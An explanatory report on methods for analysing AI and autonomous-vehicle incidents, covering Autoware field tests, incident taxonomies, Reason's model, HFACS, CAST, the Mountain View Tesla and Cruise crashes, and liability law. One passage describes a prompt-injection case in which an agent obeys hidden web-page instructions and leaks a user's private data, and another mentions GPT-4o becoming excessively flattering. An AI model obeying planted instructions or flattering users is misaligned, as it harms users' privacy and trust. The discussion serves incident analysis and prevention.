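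Companies are still filing disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), test cars covered over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the state never designed the reports for ranking systems, and that companies choose their own routes and testing strategies. California has since adopted rules that require more safety information than the old reports did.

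### A test car with open logs

The engineers reply that the California studies never had the logs. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) had them for *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*. They put Autoware, another open-source driving system, into a Volkswagen van and drove it 236 km over four days in September 2025, on a 9.9 km suburban route with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of motorway. The van recorded the main inputs and outputs of every module. After each of the 30 disengagements, an expert reviewed the preceding scene, worked out the chain of causes and assigned one primary cause.

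| Primary cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | Lost objects it had already detected (8); misread or missed traffic lights (4) |
| Planning | 8 | Stuck behind vehicles standing in the lane (6); failed to allow for traffic hidden from view (2) |
| Human | 6 | Driver took over although the van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | Connection between software and vehicle failed |
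| Localisation | 1 | Estimate of the van's own position drifted by about 2 m |

Two of these cases show what comparing inputs and outputs adds. In one, perception lost a bus directly ahead, and the planner accelerated into the space where the bus was standing. The expert put the fault in perception, because the planner's decision was dangerous but correct for the empty road in its input. In the other, the van was turning left when an oncoming car emerged from behind a bus, and the van could not brake in time. The fault was in planning, although the outcome alone makes it look like another perception failure. No sensor could have seen through the bus, and perception reported the car correctly once it was visible, but the software had no way of allowing for a vehicle that might be hidden there. Seegert and colleagues had switched off two Autoware modules meant for such situations, after finding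 that one dealt only with hidden pedestrians and the other was not good enough.

The traffic light results support the case for studying failures on the road. The van passed 312 of 316 lights without a disengagement. That success rate of 98.7 per cent would look respectable on most benchmarks, but there were still four interventions in 236 km, three of them because the software had read a red light as green or off.

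Even with full logs, the team could not tell whether the position drift came from a bad satellite measurement or from bad processing of a good one. They did not interview the drivers or rerun any event with a corrected output, and they acknowledge that their severity grades are subjective. They also left out two rides on which they knew lidar detection was not working, so the share for perception depends partly on that choice. They say their proportions roughly match earlier field studies, including the one by Kohanpour and colleagues, but the share for perception was 10 per cent in that study and 40 per cent in theirs.

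The six "human" cases don't fit this view well, because no function failed in them. In five, the driver took over as the van approached an object it had already detected, probably because the driver doubted that the van had detected it. Engineers can respond by showing drivers what the software sees, as the team suggests. Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025), in *Automated vehicles' safety*, take such cases as a sign that asking which function failed is too narrow. They conclude from the California reports that disengagements also depend on human perceptions, the environment and the organisation doing the testing.

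An expert can watch every scene from 30 events, but not from 17,000. *DRARL* (2025) describes a partial substitute, which compares how each nearby road user moved with how such road users normally move. In one case it identified, among several parked and moving vehicles, a car that had unexpectedly started to overtake and the moment when it did so. In 2,400 frames where nothing on the road had prompted the takeover, the method correctly recognised this in 92.5 per cent, and in 99.7 per cent under the assumption that only objects within 20 m could matter. It finds the road user who triggered the takeover, but an engineer would still need the logs to learn which function mishandled that road user.

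### Inferring technical causes from public reports

For most AI incidents, outsiders have no logs and must work from news stories. Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, propose the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy as a way to look for technical causes despite this. It has three linked sets of labels for cases in the AI Incident Database, covering what the system was for, how its makers built it, and which technical failure led to the harm. Annotators can add labels as they need them.

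The annotator starts with the goal, since press reports nearly always give it. She then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses their recorded methods, along with expert knowledge, to infer how this system probably works. Once she has the goal and method, she repeats the search to infer the likely failure. She marks each label as *known* if it almost certainly applies and *potential* if it probably does, attaches the passages that support it, and can add a comment explaining her reasoning.

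Pittaras and McGregor work through incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's software had translated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. The system's goal, translation, comes directly from the news reports. A search for other translation incidents finds gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that rendered "black foreigner" as a racial slur. One news report says that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks, which supports labelling the method "neural network". The annotator adds "distributional learning", meaning that the system learns from patterns of word use. The failure labels are "limited training data" and "distributional bias". They are based on a passage saying that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for translation software, and on what experts know about languages with little training text.

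By the taxonomy's own definitions, "neural network" could count as known, because a report describes the technology. "Limited training data" fits "potential" better. It is a good guess about why such a system would fail on such a phrase, but nobody outside Facebook had examined the training data, and nobody had retrained the system on more dialects to see whether the mistake went away. The van's logs could show an error happening, whereas a diagnosis made with the taxonomy is based on similar systems.

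The main merit of the marking is that it keeps that difference visible. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12 per cent of the database, their labels were split roughly evenly between known and potential. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now lists "generalization failure", where a system performs badly on cases unlike those it learned from, as known in 68 incidents and potential in another 24. "Limited dataset" is the most frequent potential failure, with 26 incidents, but is not among the five most frequent known failures. This is what we would expect if annotators often suspect a problem with the data but seldom get to see them.

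Counts of these labels are an uncertain guide to which faults to repair first, because the labels depend on press coverage, and the most frequent ones may reflect the failures that journalists like to write about. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the database's self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires, and finds a correlation over time of only 0.123.

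The taxonomy's failure labels are also technical by design. In incident 72, they describe the mistranslation but leave out the police officers who acted on it, although the man would not have been arrested if either the software had translated his post correctly or the officers had read it correctly.

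## The view that analysis should explain the surrounding conditions

An analyst who starts with the surrounding conditions would ask why Israeli police could arrest a man over a machine translation before anyone had checked it against the original Arabic. Translation software makes mistakes every day, and Facebook could not have removed them all by training on more dialects. A rule requiring an Arabic speaker to read a post before officers act on it would have prevented this arrest, and probably others like it, whatever mistake the software made.

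The basic argument of systems safety is that harm follows when the controls around a failure are weak. Parts fail all the time, and people look away, misread and forget, but most of these failures hurt nobody because something else catches them. Each time the Volkswagen van running Autoware lost track of objects, for example, the result was a disengagement, not a collision. The analyst therefore looks for the weak controls and the decisions that weakened them.

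Supporters also expect such findings to apply more widely. A better detector helps only the cars that use it, but *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which applies accident research to failed engineering projects, reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes even when the events look different. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), a guide for the energy industry, notes that regulators are concerned about how well organisations learn and want analyses that uncover underlying causes. This demand does not show that such analyses work.

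### Reason's layers of defence

The best-known model of this kind comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied errors by nuclear power plant operators. An organisation puts several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt, such as alarms, checklists and supervisors. Reason pictured the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese and their weaknesses as the holes. Harm occurs when holes in every slice line up. The holes open and close at random, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, so the same weaknesses can exist for years before anyone gets hurt.

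*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes two kinds of hole in the barriers against harm. *Active failures* are errors or violations by frontline workers. *Latent failures* are problems that managers or designers created earlier, such as a bad staffing decision. To apply the model, an analyst works backwards from the harm, lists the barriers that should have stopped it, finds the hole in each, and asks which earlier decision left it there.

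Surrounding conditions matter because they can weaken several barriers at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose three things protect a cyclist from a delivery robot: the robot's own forecast, a remote employee and a warning tone. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of encounters, or one in 1,000. Then suppose that on one evening in ten, heavy rain makes each of them fail half the time, because water covers the lens, the employee has more robots in trouble on her screens and the cyclist cannot hear the tone. All three then fail together in 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0134 of encounters, about 13 times as often. Each barrier's average failure rate rises only from 10 to 14 per cent, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would find little to explain the extra collisions.

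Reason's model is much less helpful about what to look for. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, credit him with making investigators look beyond the cockpit, but complain that his theory never defines the holes.

### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Shappell and Wiegmann's answer was a fixed set of categories, usually known as HFACS. They developed the original version from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian organisations. It has four levels, beginning with the one closest to the accident:

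1. *Unsafe acts* are what the crew did wrong. Some are errors: of skill (skipping a checklist item), of decision (applying the wrong emergency procedure) or of perception (misjudging altitude). Others are violations, which may be routine, meaning habitual and often tolerated by those in charge, or exceptional.
2. *Preconditions for unsafe acts* include mental fatigue and poor communication within the crew.
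3. *Unsafe supervision* would include pairing two inexperienced pilots and sending them into known bad weather at night.
4. *Organisational influences* include budget cuts that reduce training and flying time until supervisors have only unpractised pilots to send.

The analyst classifies the unsafe act, then asks what made it more likely at each higher level. At Tempe, the operator looking away would be an unsafe act, and working alone would be a precondition. The unwatched video would be a failure of supervision, and the lack of a safety department would be an organisational influence.

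Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. They compare stopping at that finding to telling patients they are sick without saying what is wrong. If investigators use the same categories every time, an airline can see whether its errors mostly come from fatigue, poor supervision or too little training, and spend its money accordingly.

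The lowest level consists of things people do, which is a drawback for AI incidents. When a car's software mistakes one lane line for another, no person has committed an unsafe act, so the analyst must either treat the software as a kind of pilot or start one level up.

### CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoids this problem with *causal analysis based on systems theory*, or CAST. She treats safety as a matter of control. Software, a pilot, an airline and a regulator can all be controllers, because each has to keep something within safe limits. Each also acts on a picture of what is happening, which becomes wrong if feedback does not arrive. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* present a method that comes down to five steps:

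1. Name the hazard and the *safety constraint*, the rule that the controls should have enforced.
2. Start with the physical process and record what broke or interacted unsafely.
3. Add whoever controlled that process directly, then those who controlled them.
4. For each controller, record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context, and the mistaken beliefs that made those actions seem reasonable.
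5. Look for feedback that should have passed between controllers and did not.

The slides follow Comair pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of the airline's flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from a runway too short for it. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew thought they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26, and had not compared their compass with the runway heading. Many inquiries would have attributed the crash to pilot error and stopped there.

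Nelson asked why the mistake had made sense to the crew, and described conditions that suspending the pilots would not have changed. Construction had changed the taxi route, but the crew's chart still showed the old one. Comair had received a fax about the change but left the notice out of the flight's papers. In the control tower, one tired controller was doing two jobs, and cleared the plane for take-off while it was waiting at the wrong runway. His managers had only verbal guidance that the jobs needed two people, and too little overtime money to pay for a second. The airport had met every federal requirement at its last three inspections and believed that this made it safe.

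### Operating conditions and triggering conditions

A vehicle's *operating conditions*, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the circumstances in which its designers intend the system to work. They include the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed and the state of the lane markings.

A system can do harm even when no part of it is broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers this problem, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. Under ISO 21448, a weakness in the design does no harm until a particular circumstance, called the *triggering condition*, exposes it. In the example of the delivery robot and the cyclist, the triggering condition was the hill. The software made its forecast as its designers intended, and the same forecast would have been right on a flat street.

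The same difficulty can arise with AI agents. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. When the order system reaches its request limit, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice. The limit is a normal setting and the agent usually advises well, so a search for a broken part would find nothing.

If a triggering condition lies within the operating conditions, the designers have to improve the system or narrow the conditions. If it lies outside them, they have to ask why anyone could use the system there. It isn't always easy to tell which is the case, especially for the driver. A driver knows whether he is on a motorway but can hardly know whether a lane line he sees clearly is too faint for a camera.

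### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The driver, an Apple software engineer on his way to work, died in hospital. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's data. The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph as it approached an exit on the left. A *gore*, a paved triangle 630 feet long where nobody should drive, separated the Tesla's lane from the exit lane, with the barrier at its far end. The line along the gore's right edge had faded and was harder to see than the line along its left edge.

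At 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the gore. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set. The collision warning did not sound, the automatic brakes did not engage, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The car hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at 71 mph.

An engineer looking for the failed function would find it at 5.9 seconds. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autopilot had briefly lost its estimate of the lane or had picked up the stronger line on the left. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason, or whether the low sun had affected the camera, but it blamed the limitations of the vision software. The lane estimate was the first wrong output, and the other systems apparently worked as designed after it. The speed control accelerated because it detected an empty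 path ahead, and Tesla had not designed the collision warning or the brakes to recognise a roadside barrier. The engineer would recommend better lane detection and could reasonably end the analysis there.

An analyst using CAST starts from the same error but asks which controls should have contained it. The hazard is a car leaving its lane at speed, and the constraint is that something must return it to the lane or soften the impact. The NTSB did not organise its findings this way, but they contain most of the information needed for a CAST analysis.

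| Controller | Safety responsibility | Unsafe action | Context or belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Supervise Autopilot and take over | Left Autopilot unsupervised, probably while playing a game on his phone | No alert in the last 15 minutes |
| Tesla | Keep drivers attentive and Autopilot on suitable roads | Judged attention by force on the steering wheel; let drivers use Autopilot wherever it detected lane lines | Held that drivers decide where to use it |
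| Apple | Set rules for the phones it issues | Had no policy on using them while driving | He was driving his own car to work |
| California Highway Patrol | Report damaged safety equipment | Did not report the crash cushion | Later added training and new fields to its crash form |
| Caltrans, the state transport department | Repair the equipment | Had not replaced the cushion after 11 days | Storm duty; no replacement to hand; no priority for the riskiest sites |
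| NHTSA | Oversee vehicle safety | Tested collision systems only up to 45 mph and only against vehicles | Federal policy favoured voluntary guidance over rules |

The engineer's account would leave out most of the table. The biggest omission would be the crash cushion, which should have telescoped to slow the car gradually. A Toyota had crushed it on 12 March. Caltrans learned of the damage only on 20 March, when its own workers found it, and replaced the cushion three days after the Tesla crash. The Toyota had been travelling at over 75 mph, and its driver survived. The NTSB concluded from that crash, and from tests of the same type of cushion at about 60 mph, that a working one would most likely have saved the Tesla driver's life. It would also have protected people in ordinary cars. Vehicles had hit the cushion at least five times in the three years before his death, and another hit it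 two months afterwards.

A search for faults would also miss Tesla's method of checking attention, because it worked as its designers intended. A driver following another car on a divided highway could keep his hands off the wheel for three minutes before the first warning. In the last minute before the crash, the car detected no force on the wheel for 43 per cent of the time and gave no alert. The owner's manual and the on-screen instructions warned against using Autopilot where lane markings were faded, but the software didn't prevent it.

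The driver had evidence that the place was dangerous. The car's records show that Autopilot had steered left, apparently near the same gore, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly driven him into the median again. Between 14 March and the crash, Tesla tried 13 times to send the car a vision software update, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB could not say whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash.

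Three other Autopilot crashes provide the best evidence for looking at conditions. In Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry that was crossing its path, and the driver died. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla hit a parked fire engine. None of these cars had steered out of its lane, so even perfect lane detection would not have helped. As in Mountain View, each car had allowed its driver to remain inattentive, and the obstacle was unlike the vehicles that engineers used to test the collision system. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes also happened on roads with cross traffic, for which Tesla had not designed Autopilot. In all four crashes, the same weak controls let different errors lead to a collision, although four crashes that investigators chose to examine cannot show how often such accidents happen.

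The engineer's repair did have one advantage over the others. Accurate lane detection would have kept the car out of the gore, while a new crash cushion would only have made the collision survivable.

### The method applied to AI agents

Ezell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI agents, using three categories of cause that draw on HFACS and on Leveson's work. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer can filter what the agent reads, and whoever deploys the agent can keep it away from untrustworthy sites. Either measure might be enough to prevent the leak, and a different party may be responsible for each.

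They also discuss an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. If so, the fault lay in how the changes interacted, and perhaps in a release process that did not catch the problem. Both examples are short illustrations from published material and are much less detailed than the Mountain View inquiry.

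### Where the list ends and who answers for it

Critics object that a list of conditions has no natural end. NHTSA, for example, was following the policy of the Department of Transportation, which itself answers to politicians. The NTSB also looked outside this chain of authority, asking nine phone manufacturers to disable distracting functions while a vehicle is moving.

The CAST slides from MIT OpenCourseWare partly answer the question of where an analysis should stop. Analysts add a controller only if they need it to explain an inadequate control they have already found. This excludes irrelevant controllers, but every regulator they add has a budget and a superior that might explain its failings. In practice, investigators stop when they run out of people who could act on a recommendation. They choose this stopping point rather than discover it, just as engineers choose how quickly a car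 should detect a pedestrian.

A wide search can also eliminate possible contributing factors. In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, alcohol, weather and the driver's experience. It also found that the lack of painted chevrons in the gore had probably made no difference, since Tesla said the car's software at the time would not have responded to them.

The more serious problem is that the conditions left on the list rest on very different evidence. Crash tests and a survivor support the finding about the cushion. The finding about Apple depends mainly on a comparison of company fleets, in which firms that banned phones had fewer crashes. Those firms may well be more careful in other ways, and this driver was in his own car and had already ignored Tesla's instructions to pay attention. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions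 built into an accident model shape the results. Someone who uses HFACS will look for poor supervision and usually find some. Each condition in the table therefore needs its own counterfactual test.

The other main objection is that this approach dilutes responsibility, because when six parties have contributed to a death, each can blame the other five. MIT OpenCourseWare's slides reply that blame is a matter for the courts and prevents people from understanding what happened. CAST can also be specific about who did what. For example, the Highway Patrol did not send a report that its own policy required, and that failure could be a starting point for holding it to account.

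The reply is weaker when the controller is a company that has already been warned. Analysts using CAST assume that people were doing what seemed reasonable at the time. This is fair to the tired controller at Lexington, but it explains less about Tesla. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers more effectively. Tesla was the only one of the six that did not reply, although it shortened the delay before its warnings. It told investigators that Autopilot was safe on any road as long as the driver remained attentive.

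The findings about conditions also had uneven effects. By December 2019, California had arranged for contractors who could repair damaged safety equipment within 48 hours. When the NTSB adopted its report in February 2020, nearly two years after the crash, Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for.

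## The view that analysis should establish who is responsible

The NTSB can only make recommendations, so Tesla could leave its request to restrict Autopilot unanswered. Many lawyers, ethicists and victims' advocates see this as the weakness of any analysis that ends with a list of causes, such as faded lane lines and a poor safety culture. They argue that an analysis that names no responsible party leaves the victim without an explanation or compensation and gives the company little reason to change.

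The argument about companies depends on how often they have to pay for injuries. Suppose a repair would cost a robot's builder $2 million and prevent injuries worth $5 million in damages. If victims recover damages in one case out of four, the builder can expect to pay $1.25 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. If they recover damages in half the cases, it can expect to pay $2.5 million, and the repair is cheaper. The builder knows the same amount about the fault in both cases, and its decision changes only because more victims can show who designed, approved and operated the robot. Reputation and conscience may also persuade a company to act, but supporters of this view prefer not to rely on them.

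### Four senses of responsibility

People who call a company responsible for an accident may mean different things by it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- *Causal responsibility* means that someone or something was a cause of the event, though not necessarily the only or most important one.
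- *Role-responsibility* means that a person's or organisation's role carries certain tasks, moral duties or legal duties.
- *Liability* means that the law can punish a person or organisation for the event or make them pay compensation.
- *Moral responsibility* begins with authorship: they caused the event voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They also deserve blame if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect.

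Their test for causation is broader than the counterfactual test. Suppose two delivery robots hit a cyclist from opposite sides at the same moment, each hard enough to break her wrist. Her wrist would have broken even if only one robot had hit her, so neither counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. Porter and colleagues ask instead whether an element was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. One robot, its speed and the cyclist's position were together sufficient to break her wrist, and would not have been without the robot, so that robot is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other.

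Causing an incident is not enough to make someone blameworthy or liable. In the example of the single robot on the hill, the remote employee was assigned to watch the robot, and she may have contributed to the collision by looking at another screen. Porter and colleagues would also check whether her task was fair, meaning clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with her other duties. Watching six screens at once may not have been achievable. If it wasn't, she could hardly have chosen to do better, and the question becomes whether the person who raised the number from three is morally responsible.

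The robot can have a task and be a cause of an accident, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or blameworthy, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. Questions of liability or blame are therefore about the people and companies behind the software. In law, someone can also be liable without having caused the harm. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without having contributed to the accident.

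### Who held which task and duty

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, turn these distinctions into a method for mapping responsibility before or after an accident. They recommend a team that includes safety, software and legal specialists, which would work roughly as follows:

1. List the people, organisations and AI systems involved.
2. List the tasks they had during operation and the things they used, such as warnings or status displays.
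3. Trace these back to earlier tasks in development, such as collecting training data or assessing risks.
4. Draw the links: who held each task, who relied on the result, and who answered to whom.
5. Check every task against a set of *guidewords*, which prompt the team to ask whether it was insufficient, missing, late, incorrect, duplicated, too heavy for its holder or given to the wrong one.

When they applied the method to the Tempe crash, they labelled the software's collision warning "late" and the operator's monitoring, Uber's risk analysis and its efforts to build a good safety culture "insufficient". The links between these tasks matter more than the labels. Poor risk analysis affected how the software performed, and the software's late warning left the operator almost no time to make up for her inattention.

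Ryan and colleagues also compare duties with legal outcomes. For each of Uber's failings, such as leaving its operators unwatched and switching off automatic braking, they record no known legal duty and describe liability as "not tested". The operator had a legal duty and pleaded guilty. This difference helps to explain why the criminal case ended with her, although Uber might have lost if it had gone to court. Ryan and colleagues consider its settlement with Herzberg's family a missed opportunity to find out.

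Ryan and colleagues' moral judgements are less secure. They hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its risk analysis, because staff worked under pressure and could not easily raise concerns, so the poor analysis may not have been voluntary. This is a fair excuse for an employee whose manager discouraged her from speaking up, but a weak one for the company that employed them both. The model cannot separate the employee's responsibility from the company's because public records do not identify the individuals who made the decisions, and Ryan and colleagues accept that such judgements may be highly subjective.

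### Civil claims

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an injured person can sue for *negligence*. Porter and colleagues list four conditions: the defendant owed the person a duty of care, breached it, thereby caused the harm, and the duty covers that kind of harm. The cyclist with the broken wrist could probably show that the grocery chain owed a duty to people its robots might hit. It would be harder to prove that a reasonable company would not have assigned six screens to one employee, and harder still to prove that an employee watching three screens would have stopped the robot.

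AI makes the breach particularly difficult to prove. Courts often judge a company's conduct against accepted practice in its industry, but Ryan and colleagues find little consensus on good practice for developing safe machine learning. They also point out that a company can use records of its risk assessments as a defence. This is reasonable if the company was careful, but it favours companies that can afford good paperwork.

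*Strict product liability* does not depend on carelessness. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. In 2024 the European Union replaced its 1985 directive on product liability with one that treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise from updates or from a system's continued learning, if these remain under its control.

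The new rules on evidence help the cyclist most, because the builder holds the robot's log. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the builder refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. They would therefore do little for the Dutch families whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud. The European Commission also proposed a directive to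 make fault-based claims about AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

American claimants can also sue under product liability law, and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash. But many cases settle before a court rules, as Uber's did.

### Criminal liability of programmers and firms

A crime usually requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for US state laws, a person commits manslaughter by consciously disregarding a substantial risk of causing death. Negligent homicide covers someone who was unaware of such a risk but should have known about it. An engineer who ships faulty driving software would be much more likely to fit the definition of negligent homicide than manslaughter.

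It is harder to establish whether the programmer caused the death. Months or years may pass between the writing of the code and the crash, and drivers, data suppliers and other road users all act in between. The counterfactual test is too broad here, because it would count almost everyone who worked on the car as a cause. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in *Human–Robot Interaction in Law and Its Narratives*, gives a narrower test, under which a programmer may be criminally responsible only for risks that she could foresee and that fell within her own job. A badly designed prediction algorithm could meet both conditions, but mislabelled data from an outside supplier usually would not, and neither would a pedestrian who unexpectedly slips and falls into the road.

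Uber's decision to discard the tracking history seems to have created a foreseeable risk, since the company was already training its operators for jaywalkers. But a prosecutor would have to establish which programmer made the decision, whether she had the authority to change it, and what she knew about pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Polk cleared Uber without explaining why, so that decision doesn't show how prosecutors would answer these questions.

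Prosecuting the company avoids some of these problems. Ryan and colleagues note that Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 provides criminal penalties for organisational failures, and Porter and colleagues add that many regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a proposal to hold a sufficiently autonomous AI system itself criminally responsible. A victim would seem to gain little from this, since the software has no money to pay her and the company behind it could claim that the guilty party had already been found.

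### Naming the responsible party in advance

Britain has tried to settle much of this before an accident happens. Singh and Singh summarise its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer compensates people whom an automated vehicle injures while it is driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to work out whether a sensor, a planner or a software update caused the crash.

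The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this approach from compensation to safety and criminal law. Under the Act:

- an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or software developer, answers for the way the vehicle drives itself;
- a *licensed operator* oversees journeys with nobody on board who is in charge, as in a driverless taxi;
- a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take the controls, cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while it is driving itself, but must take over when it properly asks and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

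Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation, and a company can commit a crime by withholding or falsifying safety information. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works after a serious crash. The offence of withholding information addresses a real difficulty, since regulators depend on companies for the facts about a crash, and in San Francisco in 2023 a company left out the worst part of what had happened.

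### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

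Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis published with it. The Cruise car braked too late and hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its front left wheel ran over her, and less than two seconds after the impact it stopped with her underneath.

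About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after certain collisions and reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body had made a wheel spin, which the software classified as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She was severely injured but survived.

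No component had broken. The technical causes Koopman identifies came from several functions:

- Prediction: the software forecast that the woman would leave the car's lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing it. It later forecast that her path and the Nissan's would meet, but did not consider that they might collide.
- Perception: the software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, and recognised her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided her. The software sent its braking command about half a second later.
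- Perception after impact: she was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar, and the software recorded a side impact. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software never identified them as a person's.
- Planning: the car pulled over without waiting for a remote employee to assess the situation. An error in its map contributed to the decision to move.

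Quinn Emanuel's report stressed that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman. Koopman calls this narrowly true. By this counterfactual test, the Nissan's driver is a cause of everything that followed, but the woman suffered two further harms from the Cruise car, the collision and the dragging. The Nissan's driver had no influence over whether the Cruise car would move off again with a person under it, which depended entirely on Cruise's design. Analysts therefore have to assess responsibility for each harm separately.

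### What Cruise told the regulators

Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds. They saw the woman on its bonnet and heard the bumps as it pulled over. Koopman found no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. Cruise first classed the crash as a minor collision. At 3:45 a.m. someone wrote clearly in its crisis channel that the car had moved forward with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew this by the time Cruise spoke to regulators and journalists.

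The next day, Cruise gave different audiences different accounts. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended at impact. NHTSA reportedly received the full video, but nobody raised the dragging at its meeting with Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the permits for driverless testing and operation, said Cruise had not told it about the dragging, which it learned of from another agency. Quinn Emanuel attributed the DMV's ignorance partly to a poor internet connection during the video and partly to Cruise's failure to mention the dragging aloud.

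The omissions in the written reports are harder to explain as accidents. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within a day and update the report after ten days. Both of Cruise's reports omitted the dragging, and senior legal and communications staff had approved a draft without it. The Products Liability Law Reporter records Cruise's position that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith. Cruise included the dragging in a report on 2 November, a month after the crash.

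| Date | Consequence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | None |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, settles over Cruise's failure to give it full information | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA issues a consent order over incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors charge Cruise over a false record and agree to defer prosecution | $500,000 |

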